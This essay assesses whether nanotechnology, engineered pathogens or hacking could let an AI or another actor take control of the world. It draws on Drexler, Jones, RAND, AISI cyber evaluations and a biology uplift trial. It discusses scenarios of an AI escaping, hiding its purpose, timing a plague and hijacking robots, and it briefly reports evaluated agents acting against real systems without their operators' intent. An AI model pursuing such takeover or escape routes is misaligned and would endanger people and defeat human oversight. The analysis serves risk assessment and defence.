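Here E is the energy that the replicators release in the final doubling, T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and S is the sunlight that the Earth already has to get rid of, about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The constant k combines the Earth's area with how well its surface radiates, and is about 2.8 × 10⁷. If the replicators warm the planet by only 4°C, which Freitas took to be about the threshold for immediate detection, the equation gives 20 months. If they heat the surface to the boiling point of water,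 it gives roughly 12 days. Both times are far longer than simple doubling would take.

The twenty-month estimate may be too long, even on Freitas's own numbers. His calculation releases about 5 × 10²³ joules in the last doubling, but he estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³. Replicators with no other fuel could therefore finish in about four months within the same 4°C limit. Drexler also argued that a very refined process might waste only a thousandth as much energy, which would cut the final doubling at boiling point to about 1,000 seconds. Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

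### Why the heat limit does not protect people

An attacker who wants to kill people has no reason to convert the biosphere. Suppose, for illustration, that a milligram of machinery is enough to kill one person. Killing eight billion people would then take eight tonnes. Starting from a single replicator and doubling every 1,000 seconds, the machinery would reach that mass in 19 hours and release about as much heat as a large power station produces in a quarter of an hour. Freitas calculated that replicators spread across the sea floor would become detectable by their heat when their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes, 2,500 times as much. His optimism about early detection is reasonable for a slow conversion of the whole planet, but it does not apply well to the scenario in *AGI Ruin*.

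The machines in that scenario build themselves out of air, and air contains hardly any sulphur, silicon or phosphorus. Carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen made up 91% of one of the three classical designs that Freitas compared, and under 40% of the other two. He thought a replicator made almost entirely of those four elements would be very difficult to build but was theoretically possible. A machine a thousandth of a millimetre across would need about 10,000 seconds to collect enough material and sunlight to copy itself. One such machine could multiply into eight tonnes of them in about a week, if nothing destroyed or slowed the machines. The supply of energy and matter would therefore slow Yudkowsky's weapon but does not rule it out.

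Early warning might come from watching the people or AI systems that build the weapon, but Peterson and colleagues argue that current methods of weapons monitoring would not detect the development of nanotechnological weapons, because inspectors would have to check what small laboratories were doing at the level of molecules. They think it would be easier to build a defence that detects and destroys hostile machines after release, which Drexler called an "active shield". The shield would require nanotechnology about as advanced as the attacker's, so it would be of little use if only the attacker had the technology.

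For factories kept indoors, electricity is the tighter limit. A one-kilogram factory that doubled every 1,000 seconds would become a million tonnes of factories in a little over eight hours. If building each kilogram took 100 megajoules, the last doubling would draw about 50 terawatts, more than twice humanity's current energy use. The owner's production could still grow faster than any ordinary economy, but much of it would be power stations or solar collectors, which are large and easy to see.

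### Fingers, enzymes and water

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1996 for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, denied that assemblers were physically possible. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction. Its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they would themselves be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

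Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. In the exchange that Baum introduced, he wrote that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules. The atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing would need to hold them one by one. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without such fingers.

Smalley then changed his argument. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but enzymes work in water, and he argued that a machine that depends on water can make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology" and could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler to identify any enzyme-like chemistry he had in mind that works without water, since chemists had not found one in centuries of looking.

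The claim about water was wrong, at least in this strong form. According to the Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, Drexler replied that Smalley's view of enzymes was 19 years out of date. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In a June 2004 letter, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler added that he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusion but had found none willing to defend the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, is not a neutral source, but chemists do make silicon crystals and many other things without water.

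Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. Drexler answered that whenever a reaction goes wrong, one can choose other molecules or other conditions. Smalley suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

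Drexler cited calculations in *Nanosystems*, which predict that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second as reliably as the switches in a computer. Only experiments can show how long the list of workable reactions is. If it is too short to build a complete assembler, Drexler's plan would fail even if all of Smalley's objections about fingers were wrong.

### Heat, friction and dirt

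The physicist Richard Jones thinks that advanced nanotechnology is coming but that it will look more like biology than like Drexler's gears. He explained why in a debate at the University of Nottingham, the record of which was published in *Nanotechnology* (Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005). At the scale of molecules, heat keeps everything shaking, surfaces cling to each other, and an object moving in water stops almost as soon as the force on it stops. Drexler tries to design around these effects with very stiff materials such as diamond, whereas living things use floppy materials and exploit the shaking. Muscle works because collisions with water molecules help its proteins change shape, and ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, converts energy with more than 95% efficiency.

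J. Storrs Hall, then chief scientist at the simulation company Nanorex, drew the opposite conclusion from the same enzyme. ATP synthase has a rotating shaft and an electric motor. Nothing like that evolved at the scale of cats or birds, so Hall inferred that physics at the nanoscale must be especially favorable to mechanical engineering. He also showed simulations of a bearing that spun a billion times a second with almost no resistance, and of a gear assembly that could be more than 90% efficient.

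Jones doubted that such simulations were realistic. Jones (2005), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, pointed out that the software nailed the structures down at fixed points, whereas real supports would wobble as much as the parts they held. He listed six problems and proposed research on each:

- Machine parts might not keep their shape. Some very small diamond clusters spontaneously grow a coating like graphite, and odd shapes with strained bonds should be less stable than compact ones.
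- Heat makes parts flex. *Nanosystems* shows that the tip of an arm could stay within an atom's width of its target, but nobody had shown this for a whole mechanism on shaking supports.
- Friction may be worse than Drexler thought. Where Jones could compare the estimates in *Nanosystems* with molecular simulations, the estimates were much too low. Extra friction means extra heat, which makes the first two problems worse.
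- The motor in *Nanosystems* is only an outline, and its electrical contacts would have to be extremely precise.
- The machinery needs an interior almost free of stray molecules, but it also has to take in raw materials. Biological pumps choose the right molecule most of the time, and this would need to work essentially every time.
- Nobody had described a credible way of getting from present technology to the first machine.

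Some of these objections have partial answers. In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader replied that adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of diamond with hydrogen on its surface, is stable enough to melt at 270°C and recrystallise without becoming graphite. The reader added that scanning microscopes routinely position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature, despite the shaking caused by heat. These facts are good evidence that small diamond structures need not fall apart and that heat doesn't rule out precision. They don't show that a gear would survive years of use, or a million cycles a second, inside a machine full of other gears.

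Drexler's two proposals, the factory and the replicator, differ most in their exposure to stray molecules. An engineer could feed a factory a few purified chemicals, but a replicator in the wild would have to filter its raw material out of soil, blood or leaves. Jones observed that bodily fluids are about as mixed as any substance can be. Air is a simpler mixture, but it is full of oxygen and water, the two molecules he most wanted to keep out.

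His last problem applies to Yudkowsky's story. An AI that orders proteins by email would be taking Drexler's own route, from soft machinery in water to hard machinery, at great speed. Jones objected that this route crosses between two incompatible environments and two incompatible styles of design. He could not see how anyone would manage it, but he did not claim to have proved it impossible. He compared his list to a referee's report on a proposal for a $50 million programme. He would reject the proposal, award $2 million for preliminary studies, and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

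### What laboratories have done

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reached a similar view in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The review considered molecular manufacturing alongside self-assembly, in which molecules form a structure without anyone placing them. The reviewers described the theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis", according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. They found the reliability of such systems very hard to predict, saw no experiments that could support a prediction, and recommended doing some. Supporters took this as encouragement, though sceptics could take it as a polite refusal. Both readings seem fair, since the reviewers wanted the idea tested but did not endorse it.

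At the Nottingham debate, David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing described an early experiment in moving single molecules. In 1999 Lee and Ho at Cornell University used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that senses individual atoms with a tiny electric current, to pick up one carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface. They carried it to a single iron atom, reversed the current and released it, and the molecule bonded to the iron. They could repeat the operation. Scott and colleagues report that the experiment took place at 13 kelvins, or about −260°C.

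This experiment shows a machine controlling where a chemical bond forms, which should refute any claim that positional chemistry is impossible in principle. But it is very far from an assembler. A large laboratory instrument joined one small molecule to one atom, in extreme cold, on a prepared surface. Even Freitas's minimal replicator has 70 million atoms. A microscope placing one atom a minute would need 133 years of nonstop work to build it, and if one placement in a million went wrong, the result would contain about 70 errors. Drexler's design would close this gap with a small machine that repeats the operation a million times a second, but somebody would have to build the first such machine with slower tools.

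More recent assessments suggest that the gap is still very wide. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025. Jones revisits that forecast in *The slow road to digital matter* and concludes that Drexler's programme "remains largely unrealised", while AI has made great progress over the same twenty years. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, once a believer, added to his notebook page *Nanotechnology* in July 2026 that molecular technology keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He writes that even people inspired by Drexler have ended up working on wetter, more chemical things, and he doesn't think this is because scientists have been too stupid or conservative to see the point.

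Progress could also have been slow because little effort went into it. Jones admitted in 2005 that hardly any scientists were applying for money to work on the problem, though he said this was because very few expected the work to succeed. Drexler blamed the widespread belief that the goal was infeasible. Both may be right, and if so, twenty years of little progress is weaker evidence that the goal is impossible than it would be if the research had been well funded.

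In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the pseudonymous writer Titotal (2023), who uses computational chemistry, drew on this history to ask whether the weapon in *AGI Ruin* was a deadly threat or a dead end. Titotal consulted the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty about the experimental side. One respondent, who runs a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology, was if anything more discouraging. He or she reported that reactions that looked right in simulation often failed in the laboratory, partly because real surfaces rearrange themselves in ways missed by simulations that are practical to run. The respondent expected the work to take years in the laboratory, whether a person or an AI directed it, and thought that nobody could plausibly do it in secret.

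Other readers objected that the limits of today's software and chemists are little guide to what a superintelligence could do. One pointed to protein folding, which had also looked hopeless to compute. The entrepreneur answered that an AI could learn protein folding from the measured shapes of hundreds of thousands of proteins, but that nobody has comparable measurements for diamond machine parts. This seems to me the more important disagreement, because it is about missing data rather than intelligence. Another reader thought the question mattered less than it appeared, since much weaker AI systems would make humanity obsolete before any AI could invent such machines.

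### Forbidden by physics, or without a known path

No critic has shown that Drexler's machines would break a law of nature. Smalley tried, but his arguments about fingers and water both failed. In an interview in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones instead said that shrinking mechanical engineering to atomic dimensions would be "very much more difficult" than many of Drexler's followers think. Supporters also acknowledge many unsolved problems. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, has been compiling a list of them since 2001. It includes the criticisms of Jones and Moriarty in the list, which it calls "almost certainly incomplete".

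Bacteria prove that soft molecular machines in water can copy themselves from cheap materials, but not that other kinds of machines can. The fastest bacteria divide in 15 to 20 minutes, about as quickly as Drexler's replicator, but Freitas notes that they can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. The imagined replicators lack these limits.

A machine can also be impossible even though each of its parts is possible. Drexler's replicator has to be fast, accurate, cool and clean, and these requirements conflict. Running the arms faster produces more heat, and heat causes errors that take time and energy to correct. Freitas gives the example of a tiny force sensor that misreads 0.2% of the time at room temperature, 3% at 500 kelvins and 16% at 1,000. Nobody has produced a complete atom-by-atom design that meets all the requirements at once, so nobody knows whether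 one is possible.

The takeover accounts differ in how much they depend on nanotechnology. *AGI Ruin* requires free-living machines, the most demanding version, before the AI reveals itself. Sable could survive years of failed experiments because it relies on human industry until late in its story. A state with sealed factories would not need to keep the work secret from its own people or build machines that can feed on leaves.

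An AI might also build with biological materials, which already work, instead of diamond. Jones said at Nottingham that a real nanobot would look "something like a bacterium".

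## Could biotechnology give control, or only cause destruction?

Biotechnology plays two parts in the takeover accounts. In *AI 2027* and in Bostrom's final phase, it supplies a weapon to kill people. In Yudkowsky's 2006 story, it is more like a manufacturing tool. The AI orders proteins that can form machinery, and this stage can succeed without making anyone ill. Such a tool would expand what its owner can make. The owner of a weapon needs some other way to gain control, because a weapon only takes things away from other people.

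### Biology as a workshop

Every living cell already contains a workshop of this kind. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, synthetic biologists are learning to engineer some of its parts, and many see a way to engineer all the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. Later techniques might produce organisms less and less like anything in nature. The paper presents this as one of potentially many paths.

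An AI that used only living material would avoid the step from wet to dry machinery, which Jones could not see how to make, but it would be limited by what living material can do. Organisms make wood, silk, bone and many useful chemicals, but none of them makes a power station or a computer chip. To get those, the AI would need either a biology much further from nature than any that exists or a later stage of dry machinery, to which Jones's objection would still apply.

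Biotechnology might give an actor control by making its industry grow very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the speed at which organisms multiply as evidence that industry might one day double in days or weeks, while present kinds of robots and factories might take months or years. The actor could then outproduce everyone else without hurting anybody. But nobody has measured how fast living machinery could make everything else an economy needs besides more of itself, because no such machinery exists.

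The same workshop could also make weapons, such as the bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that the paper mentions. Most writers who worry about biotechnology are thinking of weapons.

### What a plague would leave behind

Killing many people would not by itself give an actor control of the world. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population without making anyone ruler of the continent. An actor that used a plague to gain control would have to escape the disease and keep electricity, chips and factories running after many of the people who ran them had died.

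The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. For nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, they worked out what an AI would have to do to kill every human being. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

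They concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so. Pathogens gave them more trouble. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Still, the team judged that near-total lethality was probably achievable. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them by other means. In the report itself, as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes it, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk "but we cannot rule out the possibility". (The clearest threat they found was the deliberate mass production of extremely potent greenhouse gases, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.)

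The RAND team also listed four things an AI would need in any of the scenarios: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. The last matters most for control. The Sociable reports that RAND's researchers expected the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. AI Impacts made the same objection to *AGI Ruin*. RAND's conclusion is an expert judgement about present infrastructure, based on reasoning through scenarios, and would need revising if robots took over the maintenance.

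*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) mainly objected that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. That is about 0.01% of the population, the same fraction that RAND's imagined disease would spare. The Observatory argued that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction later by any method and at any speed it liked. One reader answered that this moved the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction. Both are right. RAND answered the question it asked, but killing everyone is a different problem from ruling them, and an actor might be able to do only one.

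The bombing of Rotterdam is a poor model for a plague, though. The Germans already had an army in the country, could have bombed another city, and could stop when the Dutch gave in. A contagious disease occupies no territory, and nobody can recall it once it is spreading. Threatening to release one would also warn the victims to prepare, so the capability is closer to what Pimpale calls covert.

An attacker who held the only treatment, as the AI Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would be in a much stronger position. This requires that human doctors cannot soon learn to treat the disease themselves, and that people do not suspect the AI of having caused it. If the survivors found out, they might still have to cooperate, but they would have strong reason to try to end their dependence on it. Most of the AI's power in this scenario comes from the treatment and from people's trust,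 which are valuable because of the disease.

### A state, a small group and an AI

A state has the best chance of protecting people on a large scale. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examines how the United States could withstand an extreme outbreak. It mainly recommends stockpiling enough reusable respirators for all vital workers and enough air-cleaning equipment for every vital workplace. A government planning an attack would need much the same equipment to protect its own people, or else a vaccine and a reason for giving it to everybody. Either preparation would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence services.

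If the protection worked, the state would keep its power stations and many of its factories. It might lose its supply of advanced chips, because production depends on specialised firms in several countries. A nuclear-armed victim that identified the attacker could also retaliate, because a disease takes time to spread and kill, and it would not reach the crews of submarines already at sea at first. A biological weapon therefore seems a poor way for a state to remove its rivals' second-strike capability.

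A small group could perhaps shelter its own members, but it could not run an electricity grid or a chip factory for them afterwards. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a survey of the harm people might do with advanced AI, includes a scenario in which cheap and highly destructive weapons spread to many groups. Martin rates it five out of ten for plausibility and eight out of ten for severity, and says that the scores rest on intuition. He classes it as "decay", separately from the scenarios in which somebody establishes a global tyranny. After one attack, governments might be too weak to prevent the next, and civilisation could be in permanent danger without anyone controlling it.

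Martin does not score the severity higher, partly because there is little reason to assume that any human actor wants everybody dead, and partly because a single attack by a poorly resourced group probably would not cause extinction. He also thinks the scenario may be too pessimistic about defenders, who would have far more resources than the attackers and obvious reasons to restrict the most dangerous tools. On his description, a small group might gain what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, but it is hard to see how the group would turn that into a decisive one.

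An AI cannot catch a disease, but its need for maintenance makes it vulnerable. In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, while noting that they were improving rapidly. It argues that robots could eventually extract materials, build factories and make more robots with hardly any human labour. People would have to help build the first sophisticated ones, so the change would begin fairly gradually.

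The AI might not have to build all the robots itself. In a paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots in ordinary use could be "a software update away" from embodying a hostile AI. The AI would then need to manufacture far fewer robots, but only if the existing ones could do the work it needed. Robots built to move boxes around warehouses, for example, could not keep a chip factory running.

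An AI could also spare some people and make them work for it, protecting them with the same equipment a government would use. That would reduce its need for robots, but it would leave alive the skilled people best able to sabotage it.

An AI that releases a disease while it still needs people risks destroying its own supplies, but one that waits until robots run the economy already has most of the control it wants. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits, and its biological weapons kill people who could no longer do much to stop it. A disease could still matter between those two points, for example by killing opponents who were about to shut the AI down. But the closer an AI comes to surviving without people, the less its power depends on the disease.

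### What AI can do in biology so far

The actors in these accounts use biology that is well beyond current human ability. Evidence about present systems mostly concerns an easier task, helping people do things that experts can already do. Leading language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. But these tests do not measure whether a model can help someone carry out laboratory work.

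*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelling the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

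The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is therefore a modest benefit, but the data also fit no benefit or a slight handicap.

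Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. During the study, those who had the models came to see them as less useful, while those who did not have them became more convinced that they would have helped. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. On the one task with enough data to check, people who used the models more did no better.

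The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants worked in an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to join the steps into one continuous process.

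The models date from mid-2025, more than a year ago, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. The trial also doesn't measure whether an AI can design something no expert could. Specialised design tools matter more for that than chatbots do, and RAND has compiled what it calls the first index of the biological-weapons risk from such tools.

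The trial is more directly relevant to another part of the takeover stories, the person who does laboratory work on an AI's instructions. With the models of 2025, untrained helpers usually failed. Yudkowsky's helper has an easier job, only mixing what laboratories have delivered, and a persuasive AI with money could hire trained staff instead. A much more capable AI might also give much better instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people are supposed to learn only by doing, as a barrier, and fear that this creates a false sense of security. The trial suggests that practical skill was still a barrier for novices in 2025, but not that it would stop a trained person or last for many years.

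Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. One bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so the estimate covers events far smaller than those in the takeover accounts. The researchers were also not estimating the chance that anyone would gain control.

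### Defence, and the time it takes

Defenders have some good options, several of which don't require knowing in advance what the disease will be. Patel and colleagues consider three near-worst cases: a disease that spreads very fast, one that infects much of the population before anybody shows symptoms, and one that persists in the environment. For the first, they suggest respirators and clean air. For the second, they add routine genetic sequencing of wastewater from ten major international airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers, which could detect an unfamiliar pathogen before patients reach hospital. For the third, they suggest shelters with filtered air, and fully enclosed suits for people who have to go outside.

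These measures are meant to keep people alive and vital services running until scientists develop vaccines or drugs. Patel and colleagues conclude that such protection is plausible, and that single governments, possibly with help from philanthropists, could afford targeted investments in it. However, they assume a nearly ideal response, in which officials act swiftly and the public mostly complies. Their shelters are also at an earlier stage than their masks, since they recommend building and testing shelter prototypes.

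To stop an attacker from gaining control, a defence would only have to preserve enough organised people, with electricity, communications and weapons, to resist whatever the attacker did next. That is a much lower standard than preventing a terrible disaster, and protecting a vital workforce would do much to meet it. The 800,000 scattered survivors in RAND's calculation might be enough to save the species, but they probably could not organise this kind of resistance.

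Governments have to buy respirators and install air cleaning before an attack, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that without very substantial preparations, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. The paper also expects advanced AI to greatly accelerate research that relies on simulation, such as computational biology, while slow and expensive experiments hold back drug development. AI could therefore make dangerous designs easier to produce some years before it made new medicines quick to test. Respirators and air cleaning help protect people during that gap because they do not depend on new medicines, but factories still have to make the equipment and people have to use it properly.

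Early warning would give defenders some of the time they need. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reported on RAND exercises in which participants responded to a scenario about advanced AI and viruses. It proposed better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. Detection would help less against an attacker that had already distributed its weapon widely, as Bostrom imagines. The outcome would then depend mainly on the equipment people already had.

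## Could hacking alone be decisive?

Hacking looks like a better tool than disease for an actor that wants control and still needs other people's machines, because a hacker can take over a power station and leave it running, while a plague kills the people who run it. Hacking is also easier to study than engineered plagues or nanotechnology because it already exists, it needs no physical tools beyond computers and network connections, and several organisations regularly measure how good AI systems are at it.

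In accounts of AI takeover, an AI might first hack to get money and computers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has taken billions of dollars through computer intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and they imagine an escaped AI doing the same while its copies run in data centres around the world. In these accounts, the AI might later disable rivals by shutting down their infrastructure or sabotaging their AI projects. In some versions of the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, a cyberattack also stops a nuclear power from retaliating.

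These tasks differ enormously in difficulty. A thief can try one target after another until one proves careless. Disabling a country requires making particular targets fail at about the same time. Blocking retaliation requires doing this to some of the world's best-protected systems, on the first attempt and before anyone notices. Even very successful theft can fall far short of domination, as with North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars but dominates no other country.

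### What AI systems can do now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation company networks and has AI systems attack them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on one such network, The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control of it, starting with reconnaissance, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

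A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, that no model had completed before. Both networks were soft targets because the models started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no penalty.

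AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

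The trend is uncertain at its upper end because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process per task. The test therefore cannot measure the longest task the model could complete.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design and secure. It had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A run with GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A run with its successor, GPT-6.2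 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Help Net Security lists the institute's many caveats. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It was small, with no real users or cloud services, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

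OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the designation also obliged it to strengthen its safeguards, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate.

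Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found a more definite limit. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But "hardened" evidently covers targets as different as a well-maintained browser and a nuclear command post, and evidence about browsers is only weak evidence about command posts.

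Some of this ability has already affected outsiders. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports several incidents that year, including one at AISI itself, in which AI agents under evaluation acted against real people or systems in ways their operators had not intended.

### Why scholars doubt that cyberattacks win wars

Scholars of conflict have explained why even spectacular hacks rarely change who holds power. Some of their reasons depend on skilled human hackers being scarce and expensive, and will weaken if AI makes such work cheap. Others concern what computers can do to the physical world, or how victims respond, and cheap labour would weaken these much less.

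In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid followed the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz in arguing that an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions. He classed politically motivated cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are all much older than computers.

Rid's argument does not depend on what hackers cost. But it is partly about the definition of war, and an AI that took over through sabotage, espionage and subversion would be in control whether or not that counted as war. His more lasting point is that code can hurt people only indirectly, usually through a machine. How much protection this gives depends on which machines people connect to networks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI able to hack humanoid robots would gain immediate leverage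 in the physical world, so this protection should weaken as capable robots become common.

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argued that the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary. Unless the attacker follows up with physical force, the victim repairs its systems and may strike back. Threats work poorly too, because an attacker who reveals enough to be believed also helps the target fix the weakness. Gartzke therefore expected cyberattacks to be most useful to states that already had strong armies.

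The point about repair is weaker if the attacker has thousands of AI hackers, which could break a network again each time its owners restored it. Some physical damage is also slow to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the large transformers in electricity grids can take years to replace. But the defenders would have AI too, and they could disconnect equipment or run it by hand. A country without electricity might suffer terribly but still have an army, while an AI without robots or human allies would have no force to send in. The AI also couldn't black out the whole world, because its own computers need power.

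The best-known act of digital sabotage is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that the case suggests cyberweapons tend to help the strong more than the weak, although many commentators took it as proof that they would let the weak hurt the strong. The operation required years of work, detailed intelligence about one plant, specialists in several fields and probably rehearsals on real centrifuges. It broke roughly a thousand machines and delayed Iran's programme only modestly.

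Much of that cost was expert labour, which AI could make far cheaper, but an attacker would still need information about the plant. If the details of an isolated facility are not online, an AI cannot work them out by reasoning alone and may need a spy or a copy of the equipment. In Zero Energy, the models overcame unfamiliar defences by forming hypotheses and running experiments on the target itself, which is evidence that AI can do more than repeat known attacks. But nobody was watching when those experiments failed, and the operators of a secret plant would probably investigate such failures.

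A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, predicts that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations that affect physical equipment, or help from insiders. An AI might get this human help by bribing or persuading insiders, though each recruit would be another person who could report it.

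Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that hackers turn a victim's own systems against it, which usually requires them to stay hidden in systems they did not design. They want to act quickly, cause intense effects and keep control of the result, but improving one tends to worsen the others.

His evidence came from operations against Ukraine that governments and researchers have linked to Russia. In December 2015, after long preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people, and the power companies restored it within about six hours. In 2017 a program called NotPetya caused far greater damage by spreading automatically, but it also spread well beyond Ukraine and hit some Russian companies.

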